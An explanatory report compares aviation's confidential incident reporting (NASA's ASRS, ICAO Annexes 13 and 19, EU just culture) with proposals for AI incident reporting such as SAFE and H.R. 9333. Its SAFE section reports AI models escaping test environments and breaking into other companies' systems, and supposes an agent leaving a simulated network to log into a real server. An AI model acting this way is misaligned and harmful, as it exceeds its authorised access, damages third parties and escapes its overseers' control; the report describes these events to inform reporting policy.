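# The aviation model for AI incident reporting: NASA's reporting system, ICAO rules and just culture

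## How does aviation's reporting system work, and whom does it protect?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a United States government programme that collects voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who uses the country's airspace. NASA has run it since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, funds the programme and waives these penalties for many of those who report. NASA removes names from the reports, alerts whoever can fix the problem and publishes a selection. Railways and hospitals have copied the design, and many proposals for reporting AI failures now cite it. People often confuse ASRS with the international rules for investigating accidents and with just culture, a principle about which mistakes deserve punishment.

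### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Boeing 727 bound for Dulles airport, outside Washington, hit a mountain about 25 miles short of the runway. All 92 people aboard died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach without stating an altitude, and they descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe.

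Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it to United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS exists because the country had no system for passing such a warning from one airline to the rest.

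That account is correct but omits that the regulator, the FAA, also knew of the danger, so a channel between airlines would have fixed only part of the problem. The FAA had heard about United's near miss, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, says in *Secret is safe*, from the pilots' association AOPA, that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 about clearances that gave no altitude, calling the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December but cancelled it six months later.

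The FAA first tried running a reporting programme itself, which it launched in spring 1975 with a promise of leniency. By AOPA's account, the programme had received no reports after six months. Pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could punish them. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data in an earlier joint study of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. The FAA asked NASA to act as the go-between because NASA had researchers who studied human error and had no power to punish anyone.

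### One report, from form to database

The person reporting an event writes an account of it and puts their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. Most reports now come through airlines, which forward them from their internal reporting schemes. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a filing on paperwork costs, NASA estimates that airlines forward about 107,100 of the roughly 126,000 reports the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives each year.

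Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly current or former pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They first pick out reports of crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover. NASA forwards these with the reporter's name attached. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and has no power to punish.

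NASA's reporting system is confidential rather than anonymous because an analyst may need to telephone the reporter to clear something up, so NASA has to know for a short time who wrote the report. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and returns it as proof of filing, keeping no copy. Analysts delete whatever could identify the reporter or anyone named in the text (de-identification), and NASA destroys the original. The FAA and NASA both state that no reporter's identity has ever leaked.

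If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert message to whoever can remove it. One alert in 2023 led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted X that crews could misread in bad weather. Another revealed that two official charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern.

NASA sorts every report into broad categories, but only some get detailed coding and a place in the public database. AOPA put that share at about 7% around 2018. Money is one constraint. Connell, then the director, told the news outlet InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997.

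Before the aviation organisations would recommend ASRS to their members in 1976, they also had the FAA agree to remove airline names and the make and model of aircraft from the database. Reynard, who directed ASRS until 1996, describes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* how analysts were still deleting company and aircraft names nearly two decades later. The database now includes aircraft types again. NASA has searched it for the FAA to find reports of a particular warning on the Boeing 737, and its newsletter now prints model names. Airline names are still left out, so a researcher can look for trouble with a type of aircraft but cannot compare two airlines.

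### What the FAA promises

The FAA makes two promises. First, a regulation bars the agency from using a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The second promise concerns the penalty when the FAA has learned of the event in some other way, such as from radar. This second promise is what people usually mean by the limited immunity of ASRS.

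The terms are in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if:

1. the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
2. it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the qualification or competence to fly;
3. the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
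4. the person proves that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it.

Suppose a pilot with a clean record misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace. A controller sees it on radar and tells the FAA. The pilot reports to NASA on the seventh day, gets the stamped strip back and shows it when the FAA opens a case. The FAA records a violation but imposes no penalty. The finding still counts as an earlier violation if the pilot errs again within five years. The cases below each change one of these facts.

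| The changed fact | Does NASA protect the name? | Can the FAA fine or suspend? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| The pilot entered on purpose | Yes, unless it was a crime | Yes, on evidence from elsewhere |
| The flight ended in an accident | No | Yes |
| The FAA found a violation three years ago | Yes | Yes, on evidence from elsewhere |
| The pilot knew at once but reported on day 11 | Yes | Yes, on evidence from elsewhere |

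In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court interpreted "inadvertent" narrowly. It upheld the suspension of an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport, even though he had reported the landing to NASA. The judges reasoned that knocking over a cup is inadvertent, but placing it on the edge of a table is a choice.

The waiver binds only the FAA and covers only two penalties. The circular doesn't address private lawsuits or action by an employer, and it doesn't promise that a licence won't be revoked. NASA's filing mentions protection against "employment action", but in a sentence that covers both ASRS and a sister scheme for railways, which rests on agreements with the rail companies. Many airline employees are also covered by an agreement between their airline, their union and the FAA, under which the FAA treats mistakes reported to the company's own programme leniently.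 In a lawsuit, the practical protection is that NASA no longer has a name to hand over, but a lawyer can still question the pilot directly.

A pilot's report also does not excuse the airline. NASA describes its reporters as individuals, not businesses, and the FAA wrote the waiver for a "he or she" with a personal record. This distinction matters a good deal when a company wants to report. The FAA handles company information separately. In October 2026 it issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share, as Ryan reported in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (2026).

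### The narrowing of 1979

The original terms were much more generous. From 1976, one timely report protected everyone involved in the event, and the FAA dropped its inquiry once it learned that a report existed. In March 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only confidentiality.

Bond told Congress that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. He said at least one airline was giving its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, disputed how much harm the waiver had done. About 28% of the blocked actions had lapsed because the FAA did not ask NASA within the 45 days allowed, and in another 40% Burton found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. Eisenbraun covers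 both arguments at length. On these numbers, Burton was more convincing about the scale of the problem, but Bond was right to object in principle that a pilot could break a rule in front of witnesses and escape enforcement because a colleague had mailed in a form.

They reached a compromise that took effect in July 1979. The waiver now covered only people who filed a report and could prove they had filed it, and people with an earlier violation no longer qualified. The FAA would continue each investigation until it reached a finding. In exchange, the FAA wrote the ban on using reports as evidence into its regulations.

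Defenders of the old waiver had warned that people would stop submitting reports if it was narrowed. Before the change, more than 5,000 reports were arriving each year, compared with the 2,000 the designers had expected. Connell, in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, gives totals of 21,022 for 1988 and 34,348 for 1998. Reporting may have dipped briefly around 1980, but there was no lasting collapse. Reynard argues that keeping the broad waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme.

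The FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses from 1968 to 1971. It revoked the scheme's immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that the agency gave the scheme up. This is thin evidence that reporting depends on immunity, because it is only one scheme and pilots distrusted the FAA anyway. Reynard thought a system might conceivably succeed without the waiver of penalties, but never without the ban on using reports in enforcement. Fear of punishment is not the only reason people report, since about 42% of reports involve no infraction, according to AOPA.

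The waiver does seem to have some effect on who reports. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so reports, but in June 2026 they sent 432 out of 11,992, or less than 4%. Connell attributes the drop to controllers facing different discipline and gaining less from the waiver. The drop overstates the waiver's effect, though, because controllers now have their own reporting programme and airlines' bulk forwarding of reports has increased the total.

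### Accident investigation and just culture

ASRS deals with events that stopped short of an accident. After an accident, Annex 13 applies. It contains the standards for investigating accidents and serious incidents set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The sole objective of such an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and states must keep it separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability. Investigators collect wreckage and flight recorders, interview witnesses and check their accounts against one another. ASRS analysts may do none of this, and their mandate forbids them even to contact other people to verify a report.

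Annex 13 also limits the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical details and investigators' opinions to the investigation itself. A state may release them for another purpose only if the authority it has designated, often a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to this and future investigations. Witnesses therefore have no guarantee that their statements will stay secret.

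Annex 19, ICAO's standards for safety management, extends similar protection to everyday reporting. States must set up a voluntary reporting system and protect the information it collects. They can lift the protection where the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime, or where the need for the information, for justice or safety, outweighs the damage to future reporting. NASA lists systems modelled on ASRS in more than a dozen countries, beginning with Britain's in 1982.

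These exceptions rest on the principle of just culture, which has its most developed legal form in European Union Regulation 376/2014. The regulation protects front-line staff from punishment for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone severely and manifestly disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails to take professional care.

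Several parties decide whom the system protects. Each employer must consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules on just culture, and a national body hears complaints that an employer has broken the principle. Prosecutors and judges keep their powers under national criminal law. In the American scheme, the FAA makes the initial decision on whether a violation was inadvertent, and that decision can be appealed.

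The EU and American systems protect people in different situations. The EU regulation bars employers from penalising staff over what they report, which the ASRS waiver does not do. It also directs governments not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report. The ASRS waiver, however, protects people even when the FAA discovers the breach itself.

### Does anyone act on the warnings?

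ASRS is a success by volume. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023, or 106,087 for the year. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts. By April 2026 the totals had passed 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year.

Alerts have not kept pace with reports. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, ASRS turned 1,464 reports into 130 alert bulletins in its first quarter and received responses to 108 of them. In June 2026, nearly 12,000 reports produced 35 alerts. Some of the gap must come from duplicates and from minor events that airlines forward in bulk. It is hard to judge from outside how much comes from a small staff.

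The number of reports cannot show how often an event happens, because people choose whether to report. A new form, a new airline agreement or a news story can change the count while the hazard stays the same. NASA's own paper *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that the reports are not a representative sample, "although they are sometimes treated as such". SKYbrary, a reference site, gives the same warning in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

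The benefit is also hard to measure, since nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. The best evidence is the specific fixes that followed reports. In the late 1970s, two pilots reported that controllers at Las Vegas had assigned them 3,500 feet in an area where, as one of them learned, the safe minimum was 4,800. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. NASA also credits ASRS with a considerable part in the 1981 rule against non-essential talk in the cockpit at critical moments.

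Under Annex 13, states should publish the final report on an accident, within twelve months if possible. Many publish late or never, so an airline in one country may never learn why an aircraft crashed in another. IATA, the airlines' association, has long complained about the late and missing reports.

In each of the repairs, somebody with authority chose to act, and ASRS has no authority of its own. A collision in Washington shows what can happen when those with authority do not act. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided in the dark on the approach to Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

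As with TWA 514, the FAA had been told about the danger before the crash. The NTSB later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the gap was under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Voluntary reports and FAA records going back to 2011 showed that a helicopter set off a cockpit collision alarm at least once a month. The FAA did not move the helicopter route until after the crash. In January 2026, the NTSB listed the FAA's placement of that route among the causes, along with its failure to act on the data and on earlier recommendations.

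Some of the problems that led to the fatal D.C. collision would have been difficult for anyone to report, since a crew that trusts an incorrect altimeter reading doesn't know anything is wrong. The Army's investigation cited erroneous altitude readings along with poor training and monitoring (Daleo, *Army Report Highlights Failures Leading Up to Fatal D.C. Collision*, 2026).

In November 2026 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Aviation Safety in the National Capital Region* (2026). Hazardous gaps that contributed to the collision remain, according to Daleo's *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (2026). AIN's *Task Group* (2026) points to an unresolved conflict over the altitudes required on routes in the area.

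A similar warning is still unresolved at Teterboro, a busy airport for private jets near New York. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), the August issue of its newsletter, includes a controller's account of a jet on final approach and a small aircraft on a collision course. Neither was on the controller's frequency, and the rules did not require the small aircraft to call the tower. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. NASA published the plea, but it does not verify reports and cannot order a change to an approach.

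## What do proposals for AI incident reporting take from aviation?

Most people who propose a reporting system for AI failures make some version of this argument:

1. Companies that build AI models (developers) and organisations that put them to use (deployers) repeat each other's failures, because nobody tells them what went wrong elsewhere.
2. People who know about near misses keep quiet when speaking up could bring punishment, a lawsuit or bad publicity.
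3. Pilots spoke up once they had a recipient they trusted and some protection from punishment, and people who work with AI would do the same.
4. Their reports would contain information that never reaches the press.

They conclude that somebody should set up a trusted recipient for AI reports and protect the people who use it.

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, wrote that companies keep making the same mistakes because the field has no collective memory. The claim that failures repeat is plausible but rests mostly on analogy. The paper's examples are single failures, and none shows one company repeating another's mistake. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, give a separate reason to collect reports: many risks depend on how people use a model, so testing before release can't reveal them.

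Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) supports the claim about silence more directly. It describes outside researchers who find flaws in AI systems but lack legal protection and have nowhere suitable to send their findings. Its proposed remedies include legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research. This resembles the FAA's waiver more closely than most proposals that cite aviation do, because developers would give up some of their power to punish the researchers.

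Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that near misses would be the most valuable reports. A break-in makes headlines, he said, but "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published." (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself.) Krell added that such a failure often leaves no software bug to patch, so the usual channels for reporting security holes don't suit it.

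### A public record of failures

The AI Incident Database, the first large project to cite aviation, adopted aviation's practice of archiving past accidents but not its confidential reporting. The database opened to the public in November 2020. It began at the Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies and has both company and civil-society representatives on its board. McGregor modeled the database on the NTSB's searchable archive of investigated accidents. He gave such archives part of the credit for aviation's safety record, noting that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970.

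Anyone can submit a link to a published account of an AI failure to the AI Incident Database. Editors review the submissions and group all accounts of the same event under one number. Incident 3, for example, covers the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and had 18 accounts attached in 2020. McGregor imagined a manager at a social network searching the database before launching automatic translation. The manager would find the case of a user who was arrested after software translated "good morning" as "attack them", and might decide to label machine translations clearly.

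By September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents (Dixon and Frase, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, 2024). A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,100 entries but classified harms differently, so the two are hard to compare.

Entries in the AI Incident Database are usually based on journalism rather than the flight data and expert investigations behind entries in the NTSB's archive. The database therefore has no confidential sources to protect, but it also gives companies no reason to reveal anything new.

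### Confidential reports of near misses

Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that cataloguing press reports does not prevent incidents, and that developers, designers and deployers should have incentives to report near misses. A report of a near miss can explain what stopped the harm, which a report of a disaster usually cannot. Shrishak suggested that aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach could serve as a guide.

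*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an American version in which Congress would create an AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies, so it would have the role that NASA has for the FAA.

Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and members of the public could report to the hub. They could describe harm that had happened or a situation that could plausibly lead to it, including a dangerous capability found before a model's release. The form would require very little detail, though reporters could add a lot. They could give their names to the hub's staff alone, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation. The proposal's estimated cost is $10–25 million a year, several times what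 NASA's contractor receives for processing aviation reports.

Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their report could also see more of its data, or see it sooner. ASRS has no such incentive, and anyone can search its public database without having filed a report.

The plan by Croxton and colleagues does not include a waiver of penalties. Staff could share reports with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, while taking unspecified steps to limit retribution against organisations that had come forward. NASA, by contrast, hands over a reporter's name only when the report concerns a crime or an accident. Croxton and colleagues expected companies to report anyway, partly because doing so "earns companies favor with enforcement agencies". However, they named no agency that had promised favourable treatment, and a company's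 lawyers would probably want such a promise in writing.

David Robusto, who co-wrote the plan, restated it in 2025 in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. This version put more weight on writing confidentiality into law. Robusto argued that databases without a legal guarantee of confidentiality mostly collect incidents that the media have already covered.

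### Compulsory reports and an investigation board

Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that voluntary reports would be enough. Their main evidence came from hospitals. New York State's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme collected 176 incidents from the state over a similar period. They also compared two crash counts from the US road safety regulator. It investigated 42 crashes involving driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021, and recorded 522 crashes involving automated driving in the two years after it made reporting compulsory.

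Both comparisons exaggerate the effect of making reporting mandatory. The voluntary hospital scheme covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, a narrower category than adverse events. The regulator's earlier figure is for investigations, while its later one is for reports. ASRS has received more than two million reports, which shows that a voluntary system need not stay small. Still, the hospital gap is so wide that different definitions are unlikely to explain all of it, and a voluntary scheme for AI could easily end up closer to the 176.

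Dixon and Frase proposed a hybrid reporting system. Organisations would have to report certain serious incidents, anyone could voluntarily report other incidents, and the public and journalists would have their own channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents and recommend changes, as the NTSB does after a crash. Dixon and Frase also wanted AI systems to collect incident data automatically, because the NTSB relies on recorders in aircraft, cars and ships. Both the agency and the automatic data collection come from accident investigation, which aviation keeps separate from ASRS.

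### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) combines near-miss reporting with the kind of evidence collected in an accident investigation. Its sponsor is the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations that Nvidia launched in late July 2026. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent from the launch.

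The draft came out a week later, on 4 August, shortly after news that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat contributed to it, according to *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) from the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and hosts the alliance. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, was one of the companies OpenAI's models had hacked. When the draft came out, the alliance had more than 120 members, and Amazon and Visa had just joined, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

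Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out what members would have to report. The list covers an AI system that:

- enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would preserve the prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool use, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved.

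Suppose a developer tells an agent to attack a simulated network, and the agent gets onto the internet and logs in to a real company's server. The developer would have to notify that company as soon as possible. If customers' data had credibly been exposed, the customers should hear within 72 hours. SAFE would receive a confidential first report within four business days. A preliminary factual report would go to the public within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and an update on repairs would follow within 90 days. The developer could explain that the agent mistook the server for part of the simulation, but would still have to report the incident.

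SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across members and recommend controls against them. They might also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations that other organisations could reuse. These could be more useful than a written warning, since a member could, for example, run a test on its own agents the same day.

SAFE's duties would bind only members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined when the alliance published the draft. The two companies, whose models had prompted the draft, would therefore have had no duties under it. A member using one of their models would presumably still have to report its own incidents, since the draft covers both proprietary and open models. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments in early September.

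#### The flight recorder

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system (ASRS). Axios paraphrased him as saying that investigators in that system can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder. He compared the recorder to an AI model's harness, the software that passes the model's commands to tools and can log everything the model does. The Linux Foundation likewise described ASRS as a system for analysing "flight accidents".

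Both descriptions confuse ASRS, which excludes accidents and uses no recorder data, with the accident investigations of the NTSB.

The confusion affects what companies would risk by taking part. NASA protects pilots partly by getting rid of evidence, whereas SAFE would have companies preserve a detailed record of their own failures. That record would make reports much easier to check than a pilot's recollection, which helps when an agent may have taken thousands of steps, but it would also put the company that keeps it at greater risk.

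SAFE has no safe harbour, a legal rule that shields those who report from some penalties or lawsuits. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". If a company loses control of an agent, a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore obtain the logs it preserved. The alliance is counting on security teams' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice president, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence, because a company risks much less by agreeing with a draft than by reporting its first serious incident.

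#### Who would stand in for NASA?

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed commercial pilot, supports the comparison with ASRS. He once filed a report with NASA himself, after he misunderstood a garbled radio call and flew into the edge of restricted airspace near an airport. But he objects that SAFE has no neutral public body in the role NASA plays for ASRS. SAFE would be run by and for its participants, with governments admitted as "non-controlling observers".

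Accascina fears that the founding companies will decide what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say. He compares SAFE to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. The American government started setting it up in 1998, and by his account ICANN did not gain international legitimacy until 2016. He proposes that international bodies such as the OECD help define incidents and distribute lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. SAFE would publish its lessons by default, and the company involved could point out risks but would not alone decide whether publication was safe.

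A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots file reports because they get limited immunity for doing so, and that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the same. He asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina called this a very good point and answered that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all."

The draft partly answers Accascina's own objection by calling for independent governance in which no single vendor or industry segment controls the findings. An exchange with its own staff and secure funding could perhaps earn the trust that NASA has without being a government agency. But it could not reproduce the FAA's ban on using reports as evidence, because only a legislature or a regulator can make that promise.

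### H.R. 9333

A bill in Congress would have a public body receive AI reports but would not protect the people who send them. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 after adopting a revised text by voice vote.

The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) directs NIST to run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, in consultation with the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST would bring companies, academics and civil-society groups together to agree on definitions, and would develop a national database or adapt an existing one. A university or research institution could maintain the database.

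The bill defines a "flaw" as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. This includes weaknesses that a near miss reveals. For incidents themselves, the bill would only have NIST convene people to consider a process for tracking them and to assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. A report to Congress would follow within three years.

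The text makes reporting voluntary, but it does not guarantee reporters confidentiality, limit the use of their reports in enforcement or lawsuits, or bar employers from retaliating. NIST would support the development of norms on when to disclose flaws publicly. These norms might recommend leaving out names, but they would not bind a court or the FTC.

According to *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the sponsors want processes like those of the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of software weaknesses. This makes the omission easier to understand, because entries in that database concern products, while a near-miss report often concerns a decision made by a person, who may also be the one writing the report.

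### The proposals compared

ASRS appears first for comparison.

| Proposal | Who reports? | Who receives the report? | What protection? | What becomes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual aviation workers | NASA | NASA removes names; the FAA waives some penalties | A selection of reports, without names |
| AI Incident Database (McGregor) | Anyone with a link to a published account | Editors at a non-profit | None; the accounts are already public | Accepted reports, grouped by incident |
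| Near-miss system (Shrishak) | Developers, designers and deployers | A system on aviation's model | Confidentiality and a non-punitive approach | Lessons from near misses |
| AI Incident Reporting Hub (Croxton and colleagues; Robusto) | Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public | Probably NIST | Optional anonymity outside the hub; protection from retaliation; no waiver of penalties | Data with less detail than the government sees |
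| Hybrid system (Dixon and Frase) | Organisations that the law obliges to report; volunteers; the public | A government agency or other independent body | Allowances for privacy and sector rules | Safety recommendations from investigations |
| SAFE (Axios; Linux Foundation) | Member organisations | The exchange | Confidential first report; no safe harbour | A preliminary report where appropriate; recommended controls and tests |
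| H.R. 9333 (House Science Committee) | Anyone who volunteers | NIST, or a university or research institution | None in the text | Left to norms that NIST would help develop |

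## Where does the comparison fail for AI developers?

ASRS collects reports mainly from individual pilots, who are numerous, follow published procedures and fly where controllers can watch them. The leading AI developers are a handful of companies, and outsiders cannot see much of their work. Critics have based several objections on these differences.

### Protecting a person or a company

Flores, a reader replying to Accascina in CircleID, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. An individual pilot avoids the penalty for an honest mistake, but a company with the same immunity would avoid the penalty for harm its product did to other people.

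Aviation does protect companies, but through a separate programme with harder terms. Under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), an airline, repair station or other regulated company escapes a fine only if it meets five conditions:

1. It tells the FAA about the apparent violation within 24 hours of detecting it, and before the FAA learns of it in another way.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
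3. The violation raises no reasonable question about whether the company is qualified to operate.
4. The company stopped the conduct at once, to the FAA's satisfaction.
5. The company has prepared or is preparing a full repair, on a schedule that the FAA accepts, and will audit afterwards whether the repair worked.

A pilot has ten days to file a report with NASA and keeps the waiver even if radar caught the error. An airline has one day to disclose a violation directly to its regulator, the FAA, and usually loses its protection if the FAA finds out first. If the FAA rejects a disclosure, it may use the whole document as evidence. It ordinarily rejects disclosures made in connection with an accident, or when the company expects an inspection.

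Suppose a regulator offered AI developers these terms, and a company found that its agent had broken into a stranger's server. The company would have to shut the agent down, report within a day and get the regulator's approval for a repair. If the server's owner complained to the regulator first, the company would normally get no benefit from reporting.

AI developers resemble aircraft manufacturers more than airlines, and manufacturers have had their own FAA disclosure route since *AC 00-68* (2016). The airline programme excludes anyone the regulations require to report failures, malfunctions and defects.

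Given this objection, ASRS is not a precedent for granting a company the waiver that pilots get. The objection doesn't rule out protecting a developer's employees, who are in much the same position as pilots, or making a conditional agreement with the company itself. But the FAA can make such agreements with airlines because it licenses them, inspects them and can fine them. No American agency licenses AI developers, so for now a regulator would have few penalties to waive.

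### Lawsuits

For an AI company, the larger threat may be a lawsuit. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) asks why companies still don't share their incidents eight years after he began work on the AI Incident Database. He had expected companies and governments to build a shared pool of data with him.

His explanation is that anyone suing for damages must show a harm, and an incident report records a harm and its causes. Courts can order a company to give such records to the people suing it, a process called discovery. The company whose engineers best understand a failure therefore has the most reason not to document it.

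Companies say little publicly about AI incidents. The AI Incident Database has recorded public responses from the developers and deployers involved since 2023, but by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had one, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with American securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

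Neither figure measures the fear of lawsuits separately. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) had already given a different reason for developers not to share their failures: doing so damages their reputation, and they can't trust competitors to do the same. They proposed anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. That could protect a developer's reputation, but a court could still obtain the company's own records.

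In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Both companies appealed in July. The sum is small for either of them, but thousands of similar suits are pending. One jury's verdict doesn't bind the next, but lawyers consider it when they decide whether to settle. On 30 October Meta settled with another plaintiff during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

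American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff avoided this protection by challenging the design of the products, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*, AI developers probably couldn't rely on the protection anyway, because a model's output comes from the company's own system.

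The litigation has also turned internal research into evidence. In a suit by American school districts, court filings describe a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then shut the research down, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Lexi Hazam, a lawyer for plaintiffs in related cases, said in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* that juries had found the evidence powerful. Many of the trials share evidence, so lawyers can reuse a damaging document. A cautious company might decide it is safer not to study the harm at all.

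McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that adds no liability. An engineer would then receive an instruction to add a safeguard, but not a record of who was hurt because it was missing. McGregor notes that many companies already gather complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve part of the same purpose without using the word "harm". He advises governments to start with security incidents, because officials and companies are already used to sharing those and the politics are easier.

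McGregor's advice would help each company separately, just as United's internal warning in 1974 helped only United's own pilots. He wants more than this in the long run. He still holds that "safety arises from a blameless safety culture" and that AI needs a culture like aviation's.

His explanation also suggests that near misses are the easiest to share. A near miss has injured nobody, so nobody can yet sue for damages over it. But if someone is injured later, a plaintiff could use the record of the near miss to prove that the company knew of the danger.

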